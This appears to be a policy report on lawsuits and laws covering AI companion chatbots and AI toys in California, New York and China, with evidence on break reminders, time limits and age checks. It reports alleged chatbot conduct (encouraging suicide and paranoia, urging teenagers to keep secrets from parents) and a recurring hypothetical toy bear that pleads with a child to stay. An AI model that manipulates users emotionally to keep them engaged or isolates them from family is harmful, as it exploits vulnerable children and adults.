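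By August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). New plaintiffs are still joining. In July, a man with bipolar disorder filed a suit alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two by adults who say ChatGPT made them psychotic.

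Foreseeability is a difficult question in suits by adults with a mental illness. A company can argue that it did not know about a user's diagnosis, and the plaintiff can respond that he described his delusions in the conversation. In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether that argument works in a suicide case will depend heavily on what the user typed.

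### Suits by state attorneys general

Most states have their own laws against deceptive and unfair practices. State attorneys general can use them to seek civil penalties and court orders without representing a particular injured person. They often don't have to prove what caused any one death, so their suits avoid some of the difficulties families face when they sue.

Kentucky brought the first state case against an AI chatbot company when it sued Character Technologies in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. It alleges that ChatGPT is a defective product and that OpenAI ignored safety warnings and collected children's data without their parents' consent, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Florida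 later asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and suicide, and preys on vulnerable people while pretending to be compassionate. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Arizona further alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they have told the chatbot.

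OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that minors need a parent's permission and that its version for teenagers has extra safeguards. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company also reminds users to take breaks and says teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could hide heavy use by a small group. If 2% of teenagers spent five hours a day on it and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

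The states' evidence may also be out of date. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the incidents may predate the teenage version, which OpenAI introduced in August. But introducing that version does not excuse any earlier breach, and Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

These suits could help adults too. In June, New York subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* says the investigation covers older people as well as children, and includes how OpenAI keeps users engaged. OpenAI says it is cooperating. If its records show how confused or older users respond to attempts to keep them talking,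 the states may obtain evidence that the woman's family could not.

### What the social media trials decided

In 2026, juries considered for the first time whether social media companies should pay for harm from addictive design. A young woman known as K.G.M. sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in Los Angeles. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, according to Education Week's *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). Meta argued that her problems came from her difficult family life. In March, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

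The Los Angeles verdict was for negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, because the judge had refused to treat the platforms as products subject to strict liability. The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases claim both negligence and strict liability, so they could still win on negligence if the courts decide that ChatGPT is not a product. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, partly by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children.

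In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended another trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement shows how much pressure states can apply when they act together, but it doesn't create a legal rule for other companies.

The jury verdicts in the social media cases don't bind courts in chatbot cases, and no court appears to have applied them to a chatbot yet. Judge Conway's earlier ruling in *Garcia* rests on a similar idea, that a company can be liable for how it designs a service even if the law protects what people say on it. In the social media cases, lawyers could separate features such as endless scrolling from other users' posts. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for those posts.

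A chatbot's maker probably has less protection under Section 230 than a social media platform, because its own system writes the replies. But a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its speech. Endless scrolling keeps users on an app regardless of what the posts say, whereas a talking toy bear keeps a child from leaving by what it says. A court could follow the social media cases by examining how the company selected the bear's words and whether it knew they would make it hard for small children to leave.

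## Laws that prescribe or ban product features

California, New York and China have adopted rules about what a conversational AI product may do, and the two states have also banned the sale of some AI toys. To enforce such a rule, an authority usually has to prove only that a product lacked a required feature or had a forbidden one, not that anyone was harmed. Proving harm is the hardest part of a case under the EU's AI Act or American product liability law. But most of the strict rules protect only children. Lawmakers' first safeguard was a reminder that the chatbot is not human, and there is little evidence that it works.

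### California's first law and a vetoed bill

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 243 in October 2025. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. A company that offers such a chatbot must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The company must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

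If a company knows a user is a minor, the law also requires it to tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That minimum could make it worth suing over a small injury, though the person must still prove the injury.

These requirements don't stop the bear from pleading with a child at bedtime. A child who plays for half an hour will never get the three-hour reminder, and the bear can still say it is lonely after disclosing that it is an AI.

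Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that autumn. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or putting flattery ahead of a child's safety. In his veto message, printed in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he supported the aim but said the bill might unintentionally ban these products for minors altogether. He wanted teenagers to learn to use AI safely.

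Industry opponents had made the same argument. A general chatbot that answers questions about losing weight could encourage an eating disorder in a user who never mentioned having one. The words "not foreseeably capable" set a very high standard, because a language model that gives a harmful answer once in a million conversations is still capable of giving it. A company would have to exclude minors or accept the legal risk.

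### Time limits and banned behaviour in SB 1119

Newsom signed a replacement, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law, presumably after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against harmful chatbot behaviour, rather than to make chatbots incapable of it. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to companion chatbots that under-18s can use.

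By default, a child can chat for no more than one hour per session and two hours a day. The chatbot can't send push notifications or, with some exceptions, carry memories from one conversation to the next. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots, so a child who uses three companies' chatbots could still chat for six hours a day.

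If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the law requires the company to either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The company may notify the parent only if doing so does not put the child at risk of serious harm. If it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable.

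The law lists fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. These include claiming to be capable of emotion, discouraging a child from taking breaks and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A chatbot that said "Please don't go yet. I get so lonely when you leave" would be doing the first two. A prosecutor would have to show only that the company had failed to take reasonable measures, and would not need evidence that the child stayed up late.

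Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a manufacturer had negligently let its toy bear plead with 1,000 Californian children, the maximum penalty would be $5 million. Families can also sue, but to recover damages for emotional harm they must show serious distress, which a bedtime plea would seldom cause.

Independent auditors must also check whether companies comply, and the first audits are due by 2029. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most toy makers and specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

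SB 1119 seems to leave a gap in protections for minors in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, including the three-hour reminder, and gives no separate date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the new safeguards do not start until July.

### New York's list of unsafe features

New York regulated AI companions before California did. Since 5 November 2025, companies have had to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users that the companion is not human at the start of a session and every three hours after that, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. The rules cover users of any age. The state attorney general enforces them, and the fines help pay for suicide prevention, as WSHU (2025)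 reported.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors on 28 October 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027. *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, claim a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, flatter the user or encourage secrecy. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

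That last penalty could affect products optimised for engagement. If a company unlawfully collected children's conversations and used them to train a reward model, a court could order it to destroy the reward model as well as the conversations.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, not only companion apps. It exempts tools such as customer service bots that can't discuss anything else. A company may provide the listed features only after it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, so a user whose age has not been checked gets the same protection as a child.

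Lawmakers softened the bill in some ways before passing it. The version that the New York State Senate printed in January would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and let injured people sue. The final law does neither. But it is stricter on flattery, which it bans outright rather than only when it takes priority over the user's safety.

One rule could make chatbots less safe. It bars them from using personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. SB 1119 and the EU's proposed KIDS Act make an exception for information necessary to a child's safety, but the New York text does not. A chatbot in New York may therefore have to ignore suicidal thoughts that a 15-year-old mentioned the day before.

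### The toy bans

Newsom signed California's toy ban, SB 867, on the same day as SB 1119. The ban prohibits making or selling a toy that contains a companion chatbot, and it expires on 1 January 2031. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as a product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. Several published accounts give the age as under 18, as it was in earlier versions. The word "marketed" should help the ban cover toys labelled 16 and over whose advertisements show small children.

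The bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) lists paediatricians and consumer groups among the bill's supporters, and the state's retailers among its opponents. The analysis relied partly on PIRG's toy tests. It also stated as fact that ChatGPT and Gemini are designed to say whatever keeps users engaged, which goes further than the published evidence about how those two products are trained.

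A toy maker might argue that the ban doesn't cover its product, because the definition of a companion chatbot requires a system that can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The maker of Miko 3 could say that its robot has too little memory to do this, but a child who loves the robot and talks to it every day may feel that they have a relationship. The law exempts some voice assistants, but not those likely to elicit emotional responses, so a toy bear that pleads with a child would not qualify.

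Governor Hochul signed New York's five-year ban on 24 November 2026. It covers chatbot toys marketed to children aged 12 and under and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026). The ban takes effect after 90 days, in late February 2027, so shops could still sell the toys over Christmas. *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the attorney general will enforce it. California leaves enforcement to private suits like those under SB 243.

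Both bans let families keep the AI toys they already own, and California's applies only to people who make, sell or trade them. For a child in California who already has one, SB 1119's rules on chatbot behaviour may therefore matter more than the ban, provided that the company still runs the service.

A Maryland bill to regulate AI toys died, and members of Congress have introduced a federal one, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

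### China's rules on emotional dependence and older users

China issued measures on human-like AI services in 2026, with rules for minors and older users. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. The draft covered AI products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users, and it went further than any American state law in protecting adults.

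Under the draft, companies could not design products with the goal of addicting users or replacing their social contact. They had to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction. The product had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Minors needed a guardian's consent to use a product for emotional companionship, and guardians could limit how long they used it.

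The draft's rule on leaving is directly relevant to the bear and the app. It required an emotional companionship service to offer an easy way to exit, stop promptly when the user asked to leave, and not obstruct the user from leaving. Pleading with a user to stay after they say "goodnight" would probably break that rule, whatever the user's age or health.

Companies also had to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and to notify that person if the user's life, health or property was in danger. Their products could not imitate an older user's relatives. This ban would protect a confused woman from a chatbot that posed as her son and asked for money, but it would also stop a clear-headed widower of 79 from talking to a simulation of his late wife. A 58-year-old with early dementia might be too young to be protected. Monitoring everyone's emotions carries the privacy risks described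 earlier, which are greater in a country where the state can readily obtain companies' records.

### How the laws compare

| Law | What triggers it | What it requires or bans | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot | AI notice if a reasonable person would be misled; crisis protocol; break reminders for known minors | Injured people |
| California SB 1119 | Offering a companion chatbot that under-18s can use | Default time limits, crisis help and measures against fourteen behaviours | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
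| California SB 867 | Making or selling a chatbot toy for under-16s | Ban until 1 January 2031 | Injured people |
| New York companion law | Offering an AI companion to anyone | AI notices and crisis referral | Attorney general |
| New York chatbot law | Offering conversational AI to anyone not shown to be an adult | Ban on twelve features | Attorney general |
| New York toy ban | Making, distributing or selling a chatbot toy for children aged 12 and under | Five-year ban | Attorney general |
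| China's December 2025 draft | Offering human-like AI that interacts emotionally | Easy exit, break reminders, and extra protection for minors and older users | Government regulators |

### Whether reminders work

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, told WSKG (2025) that reminding people that a companion is an AI interrupts their growing attachment to it. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence suggests that the effect depends on whether people already know they are talking to an AI.

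Disclosure can have a large effect on people who think they are talking to a person. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When a chatbot revealed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. But most users of AI companions already know what they are talking to, so they would learn nothing new from a notice.

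Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue, in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, that telling a lonely person that her only confidant is not human could deepen her distress. They add that people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person and won't judge them, so a reminder could encourage them to rely on it more. Their argument draws on related research rather than a trial of the reminders that states now require, but it is a good reason to run one.

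The closest evidence on break reminders comes from gambling. In Auer and Griffiths (2015), few players stopped when a message appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. A simple message led 0.67% of players to stop at once, and one with more information about their play led 1.39% to stop.

Interruptions can work much better when they make it easy to leave. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 users of one sec, an app that interrupts them for a few seconds when they open a distracting app and then asks whether they want to continue. Users turned back 36% of the time. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested each part of the interruption separately. The option to turn back helped most and the delay helped somewhat, but the message encouraging people to reflect did not help.

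The people in that study had installed the app because they wanted to cut down, so the effect would probably be smaller for others. Still, the result suggests that lawmakers chose to require the weakest part of the interruption. A companion app that shows a large "end conversation" button and then sends nothing more may reduce use more than one that displays a reminder every three hours that it is software.

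The woman with moderate dementia might soon forget a notice. If she opens the app at 9 p.m., the second notice New York requires will not appear until midnight.

### Whether time limits work

Time limits have failed easily in games and social media, though they ought to suit young children better than reminders do because they don't rely on the user's judgement.

TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could exceed by entering a code. Internal documents made public through Kentucky's lawsuit against the company show that, in a test, the tool reduced average use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. SB 1119 closes that loophole, at least on paper, by letting only a parent change its limits.

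From 2019, China's rules limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell afterwards. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rules as before. The data did not separate children from adults, so the rules may have reduced children's play without changing the total much. Children may also have borrowed adults' accounts.

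In 2011, South Korea began barring under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., partly to help them sleep more. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017) estimated that the rule increased their sleep by about a minute and a half a night. South Korea has since dropped the rule.

These studies concern games and videos, and a company that runs a chatbot could enforce its own limit more reliably than a government can police a whole industry. But a limit would not necessarily help the child with the bear. If she starts playing at seven and says goodnight at half past, the bear can plead for another twenty minutes without reaching the one-hour limit. A bedtime after which the bear stays silent would suit her better. Any limit should also let the toy say goodnight first, since shutting off in the middle of a conversation may upset a child more.

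### Whether companies can tell who is a child

Rules for minors depend on age assurance, and each method has a weakness. California relies first on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, based on the birth date someone entered when setting up the device. If a parent sets up a talking bear on her own phone, the company would receive her age. The child's profile in the bear's app would be a better guide to the child's age.

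In New York, a company may accept a user's statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. The company must offer at least two ways to check age, and one must either not require government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company.

Estimating age from a face is one such method. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the average error on one large set of photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 in 2014. If those errors are normally distributed around the true age, about 22% of 15-year-olds would pass as 18 or over. A company could require users to look at least 25, which would let through only about 0.5% of 15-year-olds. But about 90% of 20-year-olds would fail and have to prove their age another way.

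People can also respond to a restriction by switching to products that don't comply. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) studied American states that required pornography sites to check ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%. Searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48%, and searches for software that hides a user's location rose by 24%. The data doesn't separate adults from children, so the study can't show how many minors got round the checks. But it suggests that a strict law on companion apps may send some teenagers to apps whose makers ignore it.

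Age checks work best on products where children have few alternatives and the company already knows who its customers are. For example, a company that sells a toy bear for six-year-olds doesn't need to scan faces to know that its users are children.

### Lost access, broad definitions and privacy

Business groups object that these laws will deprive young people of useful tools. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the chatbot bill covered tutoring programs, accessibility software and language-learning apps. The council told lawmakers the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

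The final law restricts features, so a company that removes them can keep its young users. A maths tutoring chatbot, for example, can explain fractions without claiming to be a child's friend. But a company that can't reliably remove flattery and personal opinions from a general chatbot may decide it is cheaper to exclude minors. Teenagers who use chatbots for help could then lose that help. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND survey, which found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. New York still lets a chatbot respond when a user brings up feelings, but the chatbot may not ask about them unprompted.

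Several of the New York law's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to say where ordinary conversation ends, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, "That's a good question" might count as flattery. The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify the terms, and companies would be much safer with those regulations in place before January. California's wording, which covers praise "disproportionate to the context", leaves more room for ordinary encouragement.

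The toy bans face a similar objection. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* warned that the bill's under-18 definition could include educational products, and that a temporary ban only postpones deciding how to regulate them. Lawmakers partly addressed the first concern by lowering the age to 16. New York addresses the second by having an interagency task force study the risks while the ban is in force, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*. California's enacted text requires no such study, so its legislature may know little more about the risks in 2031 than it does now.

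If a well-designed talking toy could help children learn, a ban would also deprive them of that benefit. But California's definition of a companion chatbot would probably not cover a toy that only asked prepared questions about a story, as the speaker tested by Xu and colleagues did.

Age checks create a privacy risk for everyone, including adults. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity documents of about 70,000 users from a contractor that had handled appeals about users' ages. New York requires companies to delete the information collected for an age check immediately afterward, with exceptions for other legal duties. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies had about two months to prepare. The deletion rule reduces the risk if companies follow it, but Discord's case shows how sensitive records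 can accumulate when people dispute a result.

### Free-speech challenges

A company could argue that rules about what a chatbot says violate the First Amendment. The closest precedent for the toy bans is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. A toy maker could argue that California has again banned a product because of what it might express to a child.

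The state could reply that SB 867 covers every toy with a companion chatbot, whatever the chatbot says, and that it responds to the risks of a product whose maker can't check its replies beforehand. That argument may help the state avoid the strictest level of review, but a court could still see a ban on a whole medium as broader than necessary, especially when the state has just passed specific rules on chatbot behaviour.

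New York's feature rules are more vulnerable to legal challenge because they depend on what the chatbot says. The law forbids a chatbot to present itself to a minor as a fictional character who is human or has human emotions, so a 17-year-old could not rehearse a scene with a chatbot playing Juliet. The state has a stronger case for rules against sexual conversations with children and against deception, such as a chatbot claiming to be a real person. Rules requiring notice that a chatbot is AI are probably the easiest to defend, since courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts.

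Two decisions from 2025 give states some support for such laws. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. That case concerned material minors have no right to see, but most of what a chatbot says is lawful for them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law on addictive social media feeds for minors, but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts by default. A court that followed this approach might accept SB 1119's time limits, which apply whatever the chatbot says, but examine its list of forbidden statements more closely.

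### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override state AI laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. Levy reported that by late October 2026, Congress had done little to regulate AI and the president had warned states not to regulate it.

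An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Companies can fairly complain about following fifty sets of rules, and New York and California already have different rules on flattery, memory and age checks. Defenders of the state laws usually reply that states should not have to withdraw their protections before Congress has provided any.

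The December order said the proposed federal law should not override state child safety laws. That exception would help protect the rules that cover the bear. It would not cover a state law written for adults with dementia, so the federal law could override the few protections the woman has.

### What reaches the bear and the woman

| Law | The bear and the child | The app and the woman |
|---|---|---|
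| California SB 243 | The plea is legal | The plea is legal |
| California SB 1119 | The company must take reasonable measures against the plea | Helps only if minors can use the app and the company treats every user as a child |
| California SB 867 | Nobody may sell the bear | Does not apply |
| New York companion law | The plea is legal | The plea is legal, but she gets notices |
| New York chatbot law | The plea is illegal | The plea is illegal until the company establishes that she is an adult |
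| New York toy ban | Nobody may sell the bear | Does not apply |
| China's December 2025 draft | The bear must let the child leave | The app must let her leave and encourage her to name an emergency contact |

SB 243's notice requirement does not protect the woman because, like the FTC's usual test for deception, it depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled. A rule based on how the company's actual users understood the product would serve her better, though it would require the company to find out how they understood it.

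As under the proposed KIDS Act, her best protection in both California and New York comes from rules for children, and she loses it once the company establishes her age. In California, a company whose app is open to minors can avoid checking ages by giving everyone a child's protections, including the one-hour limit. In New York, the app can't plead with her to keep talking unless it has confirmed that she is over 18, so a company that profits from long conversations has a strong reason to check quickly. After that, the app could ask her not to go to bed, even at the age of 80.
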